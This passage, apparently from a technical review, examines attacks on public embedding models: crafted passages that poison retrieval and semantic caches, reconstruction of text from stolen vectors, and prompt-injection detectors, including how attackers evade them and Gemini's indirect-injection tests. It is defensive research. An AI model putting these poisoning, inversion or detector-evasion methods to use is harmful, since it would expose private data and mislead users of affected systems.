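Li and colleagues also tried to spread out the vectors of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B by penalising high cosines during further training. On a dataset of financial questions, the average cosine fell from 0.801 to 0.139 while search quality stayed the same, as the idealised model would predict. The retrained model was not consistently better at handling misspellings, synonyms or other changes to the query. They tested it only on such changes, not on crafted documents. Whether spreading out the vectors would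 protect against poisoning is still an open question.

Average cosine takes minutes to compute, so it's a useful warning sign when choosing between models, but Arctic shows that it can't replace running an attack.

### Model size

Li and colleagues also compared Qwen3 embedding models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On HotpotQA, the attack's success rate with fifty documents fell from 25.1% on the smallest model to 11.0% on the largest. It also tended to fall with size on MSMARCO, but on Natural Questions the middle model resisted the attack slightly better than the largest.

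Three models from one family can't establish a general rule. The smallest of them is already at the upper end of what counts as small here, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model with 100 million parameters is safer than one with 20 million. Among small models, parameter count is a poor guide to vulnerability. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's topic test, MiniLM, with 23 million parameters, was harder to attack than seven of the eight other models, all nearly five times its size.

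Larger models may also look safer than they are because the attacks are less suited to them. On Stella, with 1.5 billion parameters, GASLITE's passages reached the top ten results for only 20% of topic queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif developed the attack on smaller models and expect that tuning it for larger ones would raise this figure.

### Two results for Qwen3

Someone looking up Qwen3 in the two studies would find contradictory answers. Both used ten crafted texts and MSMARCO's 8.8 million passages.

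| | GASLITE test | HotFlip test |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.6 billion | 8 billion |
| Crafted text | Statement plus 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
| Queries | One topic at a time | Any subject |
| Counted as success | Top ten | Top 20 |
| Success rate | 43.0% | 0.0% |

The looser definition of success should have favoured the HotFlip test, so it can't explain the gap. Model size probably contributes, but on HotpotQA it only roughly halved the success rate. The choice of queries can matter far more. On MiniLM, ten GASLITE passages succeeded for 37.9% of topic queries, while a hundred succeeded for 0.9% of queries on any subject. The choice of attack can also make a large difference. With one passage per topic, the success rate on GTR-T5 was 0.2% for HotFlip and 17.0% for GASLITE, although on MiniLM the two were closer (8.2% and 12.4%).

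Either the queries or the attack could therefore account for most of the gap, and neither study changed one while keeping everything else the same. Running GASLITE on the 8-billion-parameter model with topic queries would help separate the two effects. Until someone does, the 0.0% is weak evidence that the larger model is safe. For an operator using the 0.6-billion-parameter version for a collection about one subject, the 43% is a better guide, though the rate ranges from 26% for iPhone to 74% for Potter.

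### Separating a weak attack from a resistant model

A tester can estimate how much a better search for adversarial text would achieve without running one. Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the target vectors directly, as if they were the embeddings of passages, and compared the results with those of real GASLITE passages. They used 100 passages and queries on any subject, and measured the percentage of queries for which at least one of the 100 reached the top ten.

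| Model | Crafted passages | Target vectors |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| E5 | 9.5 | 47.1 |
| Arctic | 18.6 | 81.1 |

On MiniLM, even a perfect search for these targets would barely help, so a weak search doesn't explain the low rate. On E5 and Arctic, the targets would succeed far more often than the passages did, so a better search could improve the attack. The method doesn't give a strict upper limit, because other targets might cover more queries. For dot-product models, the tester also has to assume a vector length, and a real attack may exceed it.

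### Common testing errors

Errors that make a model look safe are harder to rule out than errors that make it look vulnerable. A tester can check a successful attack by repeating it under stricter conditions, but when an attack fails, a better one might still work.

| Error | Effect on the measured rate | How it shows in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the search too early | Too low | The rate rises when the tester doubles the number of steps |
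| Using a weak attack | Too low | Target vectors succeed far more often than crafted texts |
| Testing a specialised collection with general queries | Too low | The rate jumps when the tester crafts texts for the collection's subject |
| Scoring tokens instead of text | Too high | The rate drops when the passages go through the normal import |
| Testing on the queries used for crafting | Too high | The rate drops on held-back queries |
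| Leaving out the plain message as a control | Too high | The message ranks almost as well without the trigger |
| Running one seed or one topic | Either | Repeats differ by tens of percentage points |
| Counting a different number of results from the number the system uses | Either | The rate changes sharply at the system's own cut-off |

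## What running the model locally protects

Local deployment usually means that the embedding model runs on hardware the operator controls. This affects who can read the texts and their vectors, but it has much less effect on who can manipulate the results, because attackers do that by supplying text that the operator's own software passes to the model.

### What stays on the machine

An operator who uses a paid embedding service sends it every document to be indexed and every later query. The provider receives these as plain text, so a breach there could expose them. With a local model, neither the texts nor the vectors have to leave the operator's network. The operator also decides when the model changes, whereas a provider can retire or replace a model without asking its customers.

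This protection covers only the parts of a system that run locally. Many systems combine a local embedding model with a hosted vector database or a hosted language model.

| Part that a provider runs | What the provider receives |
|---|---|
| Embedding model | The text of every document and query |
| Vector database | The vectors of every document and query, often with the documents' text beside them |
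| Language model | The user's question and the passages retrieved for it |

In Ben-Tov and Sharif's test of Open WebUI, the application retrieved passages with the open MiniLM model, but OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. OpenAI therefore received the top three passages for each question as text. A company that used this setup with its personnel files would send OpenAI excerpts from them with each question.

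### Recovering text from vectors

Attackers can often reconstruct some or all of a text from its vector, a technique researchers call embedding inversion. A database that holds vectors without any text can therefore still expose a person's name, even though nobody can read it in a list of 384 numbers.

In 2023, Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, which reconstructs text from a stolen embedding vector in two stages. First, a language model called the inverter, trained on pairs of texts and vectors, writes a guess from the stolen vector. The attacker then embeds the guess with the same embedding model that produced the stolen vector. A second language model, the corrector, receives the guess, its vector and the stolen vector, and writes a better guess. The attacker repeats the embedding and correction until the guess's vector stops getting closer to the stolen one. In its strongest reported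 setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

The search resembles the ones used to build collisions, since both look for a text with a given vector. A collision can be gibberish, but an inversion attack should find the original text. Ben-Tov and Sharif describe their attack as a controlled form of inversion and expect that better inversion methods could make it more efficient. Vec2text's guesses tend to look like real sentences because its language models were trained on real passages.

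In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text for two commercial models and for GTR-base, an open model they ran locally. They tested it on 800 texts of each type, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Type of text | GTR-base | Mistral's mistral-embed | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small |
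|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

Health-related instructions may be easiest to recover because many follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of". These instructions came from a public collection of prompts, so the 47.4% rate isn't an estimate for patient records. The rates also don't show that embedding models have become safer since 2023, because Elaasar and Lopes used different texts and allowed at most five corrections. A longer search might recover more.

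GTR-base has the lowest rates, but running it locally isn't the reason. It would have produced the same vectors on a provider's server.

A public model can make inversion easier once the vectors have leaked. The attacker needs to embed millions of training texts and then every guess. With a public model, they can do this on their own hardware, without fees, rate limits or a provider who might notice. Training both stages took about 32 hours for GTR-base and 62 hours for OpenAI's model, each on five graphics cards. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how much of the difference came from calling OpenAI's service.

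More recent attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, a 2025 method in which the attacker trains a text generator on vectors from their own embedding model, then learns a linear map that converts the victim's vectors into the generator's format. Learning the map takes far fewer examples than training a generator for the victim's model.

*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary language model, rather than a generator trained for the attack, to propose possible next words. The attacker uses their own embedding model to estimate how close each resulting text is to the stolen vector. They then embed the most promising texts with the victim's model, use the results to improve the linear map between the two models, and move on to the next word.

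Kim and colleagues tested this attack on 200 web passages embedded with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. On a scale from 0 to 100, its reconstructions scored 32.2 for words shared with the original, compared with 21.1 for ALGEN and 9.9 for vec2text. They scored only 13.5 for two-word sequences, so the attack recovers some of the right words but seldom the whole sentence. Those words can be enough to reveal that a note is about a diagnosis or a dismissal. Vec2text scored low because Kim and colleagues trained it on 1,000 texts instead of millions.

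The earlier methods write one token at a time and repeatedly embed their drafts with the victim's model. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) addresses this limitation with masked diffusion, in which a model starts from blanks and fills them in over several passes. Jina AI, which publishes embedding models, hosts a public demonstration.

All the reconstruction attacks compared in *Embedding Inference Attack* require either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and vectors. Everyone has access to a public model, so an operator should protect a vector index and its backups as carefully as the documents it was made from. Keeping the index on a local machine makes this easier, but a stolen laptop or a misconfigured backup would still give an attacker everything needed to reconstruct the text.

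### The same weights on every machine

The same model weights produce the same vectors on any machine, apart from tiny rounding differences between processors. An attacker who downloads MiniLM can therefore compute in advance how a crafted passage will score on a machine they have never accessed.

In Ben-Tov and Sharif's Open WebUI test, passages they had made earlier on their own copy of MiniLM ranked in the top three for 65% of the questions about Harry Potter and turned 35% of the answers negative. Before the attack, the answers had been positive or neutral. The hostile description without the crafted text didn't turn any answers negative.

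The test had only 20 questions, and the percentages correspond to 13 and 7 of them. Sampling error alone means the true retrieval rate could be anywhere between about 43% and 82%.

Using a remote language model doesn't weaken the retrieval result, because MiniLM's vectors determined the ranking before GPT-4o-mini received the passages. Open WebUI can also have a language model rewrite the search query first, as Garra and colleagues found, but a local model would rewrite it too. The choice of language model matters more for the 35%, because another model might be harder or easier to influence with a hostile passage. Running the language model locally would keep the excerpts away from OpenAI, but the crafted passage would still be in the model's input.

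Switching from a closed service to a local open model can improve privacy but make manipulation easier, because an attacker can download the open model's weights for free. The closed service's weights aren't available, so the attacker must work with a substitute, such as the copies that Tamber and colleagues trained for under $300.

Some local systems, such as a search tool for someone's own notes, are hard to manipulate because outsiders can't add text to them. They would be just as hard to manipulate on a rented server, so an operator has to consider who can add text separately from where the model runs.

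### What each deployment leaves the attacker

Manipulation depends on whether the attacker can get the model's weights. The table assumes that the attacker knows or has guessed which model the system uses.

| Deployment | What the attacker holds | How they can craft text |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified public model | The exact weights | Gradient search on their own machine |
| Quantised copy of a public model | The original weights, and usually the means to make or download the same copy | Gradients from the original, with exact checks on the copy |
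| Private fine-tune of a public base | The weights of the base | Gradient search on the base, in the hope that the text still works |
| Privately trained model on a server | Whatever outputs the system shows | Trial and error, or a surrogate |
| Model shipped inside an app | The exact weights, after extracting them | Gradient search on their own machine |

Operators quantise models to save memory. Quantisation stores a model's weights less precisely, for example by rounding each one to one of 256 levels so that it fits in a single byte. The 639 MB version of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B that Willison found has roughly one byte per parameter. The rounding slightly changes every vector the model produces.

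Rounding also interferes with gradients, because a tiny change to a number usually doesn't change its rounded value. This hardly hinders an attacker who uses HotFlip or GASLITE, since these methods use gradients only to shortlist tokens. The attacker can make the shortlist with the original model, then compute exact similarities with the quantised one. Most quantised copies come from public files or standard tools, so the attacker can usually get the same copy.

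Even text crafted for the original model may survive. Suppose quantisation rotates each vector by at most 8 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.99 between the old and new vectors. GASLITE's passages for known queries had an average cosine of 0.974 on MiniLM, or an angle of 13 degrees. In the worst case, the query and the passage move directly away from each other, and the angle grows to

$$13^\circ + 8^\circ + 8^\circ = 29^\circ$$

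The cosine is then 0.87, which would be below a cache threshold of 0.9 but above the 0.8 that Zhang and colleagues used. Usually the loss would be smaller, because the two vectors would rarely move in exactly opposite directions. The 8 degrees are an assumption, though, and rounding may affect crafted text more than ordinary text.

Private fine-tuning changes the model's weights in ways the attacker can't see. The protection probably depends on how much the training changes the model's vectors. A short run on a few thousand customer questions may leave most of them nearly the same, while long training on new data could change them substantially.

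Tests on pairs of published models give mixed results on whether attacks transfer between related models. In Zhang and colleagues' cache tests, 82% of attacks transferred between closely related models. In Li and colleagues' tests on large collections, attacks failed to transfer even between Qwen3 and ReasonEmbed, which share a base. A private fine-tune of MiniLM could resemble either case.

An operator has the weights of both the public base model and the fine-tuned model, so they can test how much protection the private fine-tuned weights provide. They can craft adversarial passages using the base model, insert them into a test copy of the collection and search it with the fine-tuned model. Repeating the test with passages crafted using the fine-tuned model shows how much of the protection would be lost if its weights leaked.

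When a private model runs on a server, an attacker has to work from the system's outputs, so the operator should check that an internal service doesn't return vectors or scores that no user needs.

Keeping the model private also hinders inversion. Most of these attacks require the attacker either to query the model or to have some of the original texts with their vectors, so a stolen index alone is not enough for them.

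An app that computes embeddings on a phone has to contain the model's weights or download them. The developer can encrypt the file, but the app must decrypt it to run the model on a phone the user controls, so a determined user can extract the weights.

Apple's NeuralHash, an image model, is a precedent. It turns a picture into a short code that should stay the same if someone resizes or compresses the picture, and Apple planned to use it to detect known child abuse images. In August 2021, a developer extracted the model from Apple's operating system and published instructions for converting it into a standard format. Other people soon used the model to make unrelated pictures with matching codes. Apple replied that the extracted model wasn't the final version and that the system's design included a second, undisclosed check on Apple's servers.

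Crafting adversarial text is harder than altering images, but extracting a model from an app doesn't depend on which of the two it processes. A developer who puts a private text embedding model into an app should expect someone to extract it.

### A secret added to every prompt

An operator can also keep using a public model but make a secret change to its input. Zhang and colleagues tested this on semantic caches. The cache selects five random tokens once and adds them to every prompt before computing the vector, both when storing an answer and when looking one up. They call these tokens a salt, after the random data that websites add to passwords before hashing them.

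The salt was tested before the prompt, after it, and before it with a label. For both GPTCache and the key-value cache, the table gives the percentage-point reduction in matches with a planted entry and in harmful replies.

| Position of the salt | GPTCache: matches | GPTCache: harmful replies | Key-value cache: matches | Key-value cache: harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prompt | 19.2 | 25.4 | 10.8 | 20.2 |
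| After the prompt | 9.5 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| Before the prompt, with a label | 21.0 | 24.8 | 10.7 | 19.8 |

Without a salt, the attack matched 83% to 87% of questions on GPTCache, depending on the version. Even the best salt placement reduced this by at most 21 percentage points, so the attack still matched more than 60% of questions.

The attacker doesn't need to know the salt, even though MiniLM's vocabulary allows about $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ different five-token salts, far too many to try. Salting works for passwords because a hash function scatters similar inputs, whereas an embedding model keeps them close together. The five extra tokens move the attacker's prompt and the victim's question in much the same direction.

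A simplified model shows how little the content of the salt can matter. It ignores attention and treats a text's vector as the average of its token vectors. Suppose the average vectors of both texts and of the salt have length 1, and that the salt's vector is at right angles to the other two. If the texts have $n$ and $m$ tokens and a cosine of $c$, adding the same $k$ tokens to both changes the cosine to

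$$c' = \frac{nmc + k^2}{\sqrt{n^2 + k^2}\,\sqrt{m^2 + k^2}}$$

If a nine-token question and a 40-token malicious prompt have a cosine similarity of 0.95, adding a five-token salt to both lowers it to 0.88, which is still above the threshold of 0.8. The similarity falls because the salt makes up a larger share of the short question than of the long prompt. If both had nine tokens, it would rise to 0.96. The only property of the salt in the formula is its length, so under these assumptions any other five tokens would have the same effect.

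With a longer salt of 50 tokens, two unrelated nine-token questions whose cosine is 0 without the salt would score 0.97, because most of the input would be salt. The cache would then return one question's answer for the other. Attention makes a real model less predictable than this calculation suggests, which may be why the position of the salt mattered in the tests.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same attack as before, so their figures don't measure what an attacker who expects a salt could do. That attacker could generate many random five-token strings and search for a suffix that works with most of them. GASLITE already averages its gradients over 50 variants of the trigger, and an attacker could vary the salt in the same way.

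### What secrecy is worth

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured how much a defender gains by keeping secret whether an image classifier has been trained to withstand altered pictures. The attacker crafts the altered pictures on a surrogate model and can choose a surrogate with or without this training.

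Attackers did better on average when the surrogate matched the target in this respect. The table shows the percentage of pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that were misclassified under one of the nine attacks.

| Attacker's surrogate | Target without the training | Target with the training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the training | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| With the training | 34.84 | 36.41 |

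A defender who announces which model they use does best with a trained one. The attacker then picks a trained surrogate, and the target misclassifies 36.41% of the pictures. A defender who keeps the choice secret can use an untrained model 21.5% of the time, which leaves the attacker less sure which surrogate to pick and lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points, to 36.07%.

Fenaux and colleagues tested nine attacks on two datasets and found that openness made the defender worse off in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. The effect is small because the attacker can usually guess the defender's sensible choice. Hiding the name of a popular default model may likewise give an operator little protection, though the study didn't test text embeddings.

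Fenaux and colleagues assume the weights are secret because companies usually guard them closely, so their result provides little information about the secrecy itself. Publishers of small embedding models, however, want people to download the weights.

Keeping a model's weights secret can make a much larger difference. In Li and colleagues' tests, adversarial documents made with Contriever-MS's own weights succeeded for most queries, while those made with other models almost never did. Secrecy helped semantic caches less. More than half of Zhang and colleagues' attacks on them still worked when the attacker used an unrelated model.

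Keeping the model private also makes an attack more expensive and easier to notice. An attacker can prepare a passage against a public model in about an hour on a gaming graphics card, without contacting the target. If the model is private, they may first have to buy millions of vectors or send the system thousands of queries, which the operator can limit and log. For a company whose system gives outsiders little feedback, this may be enough to make an attacker choose another target.

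Keeping the weights private doesn't stop attacks that work without them, such as copying an expected query into a passage. A leak is also hard to undo, because the operator has to train or choose a new model, recompute every stored vector and set the thresholds again. Until that is done, the attacker can use the model's exact gradients to craft adversarial text, as they could with any public model.

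## What updating detection patterns protects

An operator who runs a public embedding model can't keep its weights from attackers, but can check incoming text for known attacks before the system stores or answers it, as long as someone keeps the checks up to date. Most published detectors look for attempts to override a language model's instructions (prompt injections) or to make it produce something its developers have forbidden (jailbreaks). Text designed to attack an embedding model may contain no instructions, so results for these detectors apply only partly to such text.

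### Three kinds of detector

A text rule looks for particular characters. Cisco, for example, writes rules in YARA, a tool designed to identify malware. One YARA rule can combine several phrases and character patterns with "and", "or" and "not". An update is a new rule, which works as soon as the operator installs it. When the rule blocks a message, the operator can see which phrase was responsible.

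A stored-vector list compares meanings instead of characters. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build one. The operator collects known attacks from public repositories, research datasets and security tests, computes a vector for each and stores it with a label. The system flags an input when the cosine similarity between its vector and any stored vector reaches a threshold, the same rule a semantic cache uses.

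An update adds a vector, about 1.5 kB for MiniLM, and requires no model training. The new entry can also match rewordings that a text rule would miss.

An embedding classifier learns from many labelled examples which regions of the vector space contain attacks. In *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, Ayub and Majumdar (2024) built an early one from 467,057 prompts, of which 109,934 were malicious. They computed vectors with three embedding models and trained several standard classifiers on 80% of the prompts. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, performed best.

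On the remaining 20%, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.764 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 0.730 with MiniLM. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random attack higher than a random benign prompt, so guessing would give 0.5. The paper also reports precision and recall of about 0.87, which are probably averages over malicious and benign prompts. They can't be the figures for attacks alone, because a classifier that caught 87% of the attacks, with 87% of its alarms correct, would have an AUC of at least 0.83 on this test set.

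An operator updates a classifier by retraining it. One new example among 374,000 is unlikely to change the classifier much, so the operator needs many examples of a new attack. A single example is enough to add a rule or a stored vector.

### From first sighting to deployed entry

Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, describe the update cycle at Cisco. Each night, software collects the previous day's research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports, and gives each item a priority from 0 to 5:

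$$P = \frac{T + 0.5\,M + S + 0.5\,E}{3}$$

Here $T$ is the priority of the attack technique, $M$ is the priority of the affected models, and $S$ is the credibility of the source. $E$ reflects how easy the attack is to carry out and to turn into a rule or training data.

Items above a cut-off go to an analyst, who checks and corrects a report drafted by a language model. If the attack has a recognisable form, the analyst writes a rule for it and tests the rule on a large collection of prompts to make sure it doesn't block legitimate use. Cisco then releases the rule and later reviews what the rule caught and missed. The company also generates more examples of the attack to retrain its classifiers, which takes longer.

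Text crafted against embedding models might not be a high priority in this system. Swanda and colleagues give preprints a low credibility score because they aren't peer-reviewed, and they rate attacks as less likely if they need a lot of computing power. Optimisers also produce gibberish with no recurring phrase that an analyst could write a rule for.

A local installation needs a source of new detection patterns. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a feed whose publisher signs each release with a key kept offline. The operator's software checks the signature before installing anything, so someone who takes over the download server can't insert false patterns. Munirathinam knows of only one such feed for language model security, the one from the same project. A machine without an internet connection gets no updates until someone copies them onto it.

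The operator should also run each new entry over the documents already in the collection. If the system checks only incoming documents, a crafted passage that arrived a week before the matching entry was added will stay in the index.

### Reused attacks and close variants

Updating works best against attacks that people copy from one another. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Weekly retraining reduced the overall miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

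The retraining needed no human labels after the first month. Each week, the researchers labelled the new prompts with the current detector, added them to the training data and trained the next version. This works while new jailbreaks are similar enough to old ones that the detector recognises most of them, but it fails when a completely new kind appears.

The test suited this approach because Piet and colleagues included only jailbreaks that people had written by hand for repeated use, and assumed that the attackers didn't know about the detector. They also sampled many of the jailbreaks from a public website in proportion to users' votes, so popular ones came up often. The detector was a fine-tuned language model, so a classifier built on a small embedding model might do worse.

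Text rules are more sensitive to wording. Munirathinam ran the rules in prompt-shield, an open-source detector from the same project, on several public collections and measured how many attacks they caught.

| Attacks | Caught by text rules |
|---|---|
| Attempts to extract private data | About 99% |
| Emails that mostly tell the model outright to override its instructions | 97.8% |
| Other explicit attempts to override instructions | About 92% |
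| Instructions disguised as ordinary requests | About 37% |
| A collection consisting mostly of paraphrased attacks | 1.7% (1 of 60) |

Jaiswal and colleagues tested text filters and stored vectors on six small language models with 74 attack prompts. Stored vectors worked better, but the larger models still complied with 25% to 30% of the attacks. With text filters, the rate reached about 42% on one model. The researchers tested the undefended models with different, simpler prompts, so these figures don't show how many attacks the stored vectors stopped.

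### More strings than any list can hold

An attacker with an optimiser doesn't need to reuse old text. The search makes random choices, so each run normally produces a new string. The number of 20-token strings over MiniLM's vocabulary is

$$30{,}522^{20} \approx 4.9 \times 10^{89}$$

or roughly $10^{90}$. Almost all of them are useless to the attacker. But even if only one in $10^{60}$ worked, there would be about $5 \times 10^{29}$ working strings, and a list of a billion entries would cover a negligible share of them. A text rule for one optimised string stops that string and perhaps a few slightly edited copies.

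A stored vector covers a whole neighbourhood, including texts that nobody has seen yet. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's test on MiniLM, the passages crafted for known queries had an average cosine of 0.974 with their query. If two passages from separate runs both come that close to the same query, their cosine with each other is at least

$$2 \times 0.974^2 - 1 = 0.897$$

With a threshold of 0.89, a single stored passage would therefore catch every later passage that comes as close to that query, but it would also catch the query itself. In a shop's semantic cache, malicious prompts and ordinary questions arrive through the same chat window, so the system would flag every customer who asked how to cancel an order. The attacker has given the crafted text almost the same vector as an ordinary question, so a detector that uses only this vector can't tell the two apart.

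A detector that checks documents can distinguish attacks more easily, because a crafted passage is usually closer to the query than a genuine answer is. On E5, the passage crafted for the question about the film cowboy's horse scored 0.07 higher than the best genuine answer. A help page that repeats a customer's question word for word could still trigger a false alarm.

Detectors for prompt injection face a similar trade-off between coverage and false alarms. Ayub and Majumdar plotted their vectors in two dimensions and found no clear separation between malicious and benign prompts. Such plots discard most of the information (the simplest one kept 24% of the variation in MiniLM's vectors), but they give no reason to expect that a wider threshold would catch only attacks.

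Munirathinam's proposal for going beyond fixed patterns has the same problem. It compares an input with 187 stored attack phrases, using an algorithm that biologists developed to align protein sequences, and allows for synonyms and extra words. On the collection of paraphrased attacks, this raised the number caught from 1 to 14 out of 60. It also raised false alarms from 3 to 13 on 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. A request to see the instructions for a chemistry demonstration, for example, can resemble an attempt to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. In a separate small test, the method caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none after they were rewritten with knowledge of the method.

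### Detectors that use a public embedding model

A detector built on MiniLM shares MiniLM's weaknesses, and an attacker can exploit them by using an exact copy of the model to make a draft less similar to known attacks before sending anything. If the list of stored attacks is also public, the attacker is missing only the detector's similarity threshold. Adding attacks to the list doesn't fix this, because the same model computes their vectors.

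Attackers without a copy of the detector have to test their drafts on the live system, where the operator can see them. Munirathinam proposes counting each sender's inputs that score just below the blocking threshold, and temporarily lowering the threshold for anyone who has too many. In a test with a threshold of 0.7, ten inputs from one sender scored 0.65 and passed. The system then blocked that sender's eleventh input, which scored 0.63, but passed another sender's input with the same score. The method can't count trials that attackers run on their own machines, so it does little to protect a detector that anyone can download in full.

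### False alarms in ordinary traffic

Attacks are usually a tiny share of traffic, so even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alerts than real ones. Suppose a system receives a million benign inputs and 100 attacks a day, and its detector catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the benign inputs. Only 90 of the day's 10,090 alerts would be real. An analyst who spent one minute on each alert would need about 168 hours to review them all. If the system blocked flagged inputs automatically, it would reject 10,000 legitimate requests every day.

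The table shows what happens to the same traffic when the detector improves.

| Attacks caught | Benign inputs flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Cutting false alarms greatly raises the share of alerts that are real, while catching every attack barely changes it. Updates can raise the false-alarm rate. If each entry in the pattern list wrongly matches one benign input in a million, a list of 1,000 entries can produce up to 1,000 false alerts a day in a system that receives a million benign inputs daily. Operators therefore need to remove entries that no longer catch attacks, as well as add new ones.

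Test sets can make a detector look more practical than it is, because they contain far more attacks than real traffic does. Nearly a quarter of Ayub and Majumdar's prompts were malicious, compared with one in 10,000 in this example. Many test sets are also too small to confirm a low false-alarm rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ benign prompts, the operator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about $3/n$. For 339 prompts, that is 0.9%. Confirming a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000 benign prompts with no false alarms. An operator may be able to draw these prompts from their own logs.

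### What happened when Google updated Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained a language model on known attacks. The attacks hid instructions in material that Gemini read on a user's behalf, such as an email, to make it send the user's private data to the attacker. The researchers didn't test embedding models or lists of patterns, but retraining a model on known attacks is close to what an operator does when updating a classifier.

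Shi and colleagues generated many thousands of successful attacks and trained Gemini 2.5 to carry out the user's original request instead. They then tested 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against the previous version, Gemini 2.0, which succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and 18% on the new one. But when they optimised new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the best one succeeded in 94.6% of cases in one scenario. They write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without this second test.

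The two tests covered different tasks, so adapting the attack doesn't fully explain the gap between 18% and 94.6%. The 94.6% came from a scenario with a calendar tool that the researchers had kept out of the training data. With an email tool that they had included, the best new attack succeeded in 53.6% of cases, compared with 99.8% on Gemini 2.0. Training on known attacks therefore made some new ones harder, but the success rate was still too high for practical use.

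Shi and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every possible attack and recommend combining several defences. In the calendar scenario, the attack's success rate fell from 94.6% to 6.2% when the prompt included a warning against revealing private information. The warning might also stop Gemini from sharing data that the user wants it to share.

### Why updating is still worth the effort

Swanda and colleagues accept that no known method stops every new attack, and give this as the reason for updating detection patterns quickly. They compare this to malware protection, where a fast response limits how many customers a new attack reaches. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a website may have nothing else to try once it stops working. A new entry takes up only a line of text or 1.5 kB of storage, so it is well worth adding against such people.

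An attacker with an optimiser loses less from an update, because they can produce another passage in about an hour once they notice the old one has stopped working. The value of updating therefore depends on who is likely to attack. It helps more on a public chatbot, where many people try copied prompts, than on a shared cache that can trigger financial trades, where an attacker has good reason to create new text.

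Entries also help operators investigate attacks, even successful ones. A match identifies the text, and the system's logs may record when it arrived and which account submitted it. The operator can then look for other documents from the same account, remove them from the index and check which users received affected answers. A text rule is especially useful for this because it shows exactly what matched.

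### Measuring an update on attacks not yet seen

After an update, the detector should catch the attacks the operator has just added, so testing on those attacks only confirms that the installation worked. Testing whether the detector also catches new attacks better requires examples that weren't used to create the update.

Randomly splitting one collection into training and test sets isn't enough to test a detector, because variants of the same attack end up in both. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research in which ordinary splits overstated the AUC by several points compared with leaving out a whole dataset. Performance on new data can drop much further. One of Munirathinam's detectors looks for abrupt changes of writing style within a document. Combined with the text rules, it got a perfect score on test documents built with knowledge of how it works, but on its own it caught none of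 the 30 attacks in a new set of documents.

Some detectors do generalise to attacks they weren't trained on. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector called AdvGuard by leaving one of four families of attacks out of training at a time. AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the missing family, with no false alarms. But all four families try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, so the three in training probably had much in common with the fourth. Each test also used only about 1,000 benign prompts, so the result is still compatible with 3,000 false alerts a day at the earlier traffic of a million benign inputs a day.

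*PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, keeps every paraphrase and disguised version of an attack in the same data split. Its developers fixed the test sets in advance and treat false alarms as seriously as missed attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) adds a test that mixes attacks with similar harmless prompts, which reveals detectors that merely react to suspicious words.

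An operator can apply the same principles by separating attacks by date. To judge an update made on 1 March, they collect attacks that first appeared in April and set aside any variants of attacks already on the list. They then run the detectors from before and after the update on the remaining attacks. Both detectors need the same false-alarm rate on the same benign traffic, since otherwise a looser threshold could be mistaken for better detection.

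Suppose the updated detector catches nine attacks that the old one missed, but misses four that the old one caught. If the two detectors were equally good, the updated one would be right in at least nine of these 13 cases about 13% of the time, so this would be only weak evidence that the update helped. The operator could repeat the comparison over several months to collect more cases.

For text crafted against an embedding model, the operator can test an update before new attacks appear. They can add the passages from one run of an optimiser to the detector's list, run the optimiser again with different random seeds and count how many of the new passages the detector catches. This estimates the protection against attackers who don't know about the detector. To estimate the protection against attackers who do, the operator has to repeat the test with an attack designed to evade the updated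 detector.

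## Defences that do not depend on secrecy or known patterns

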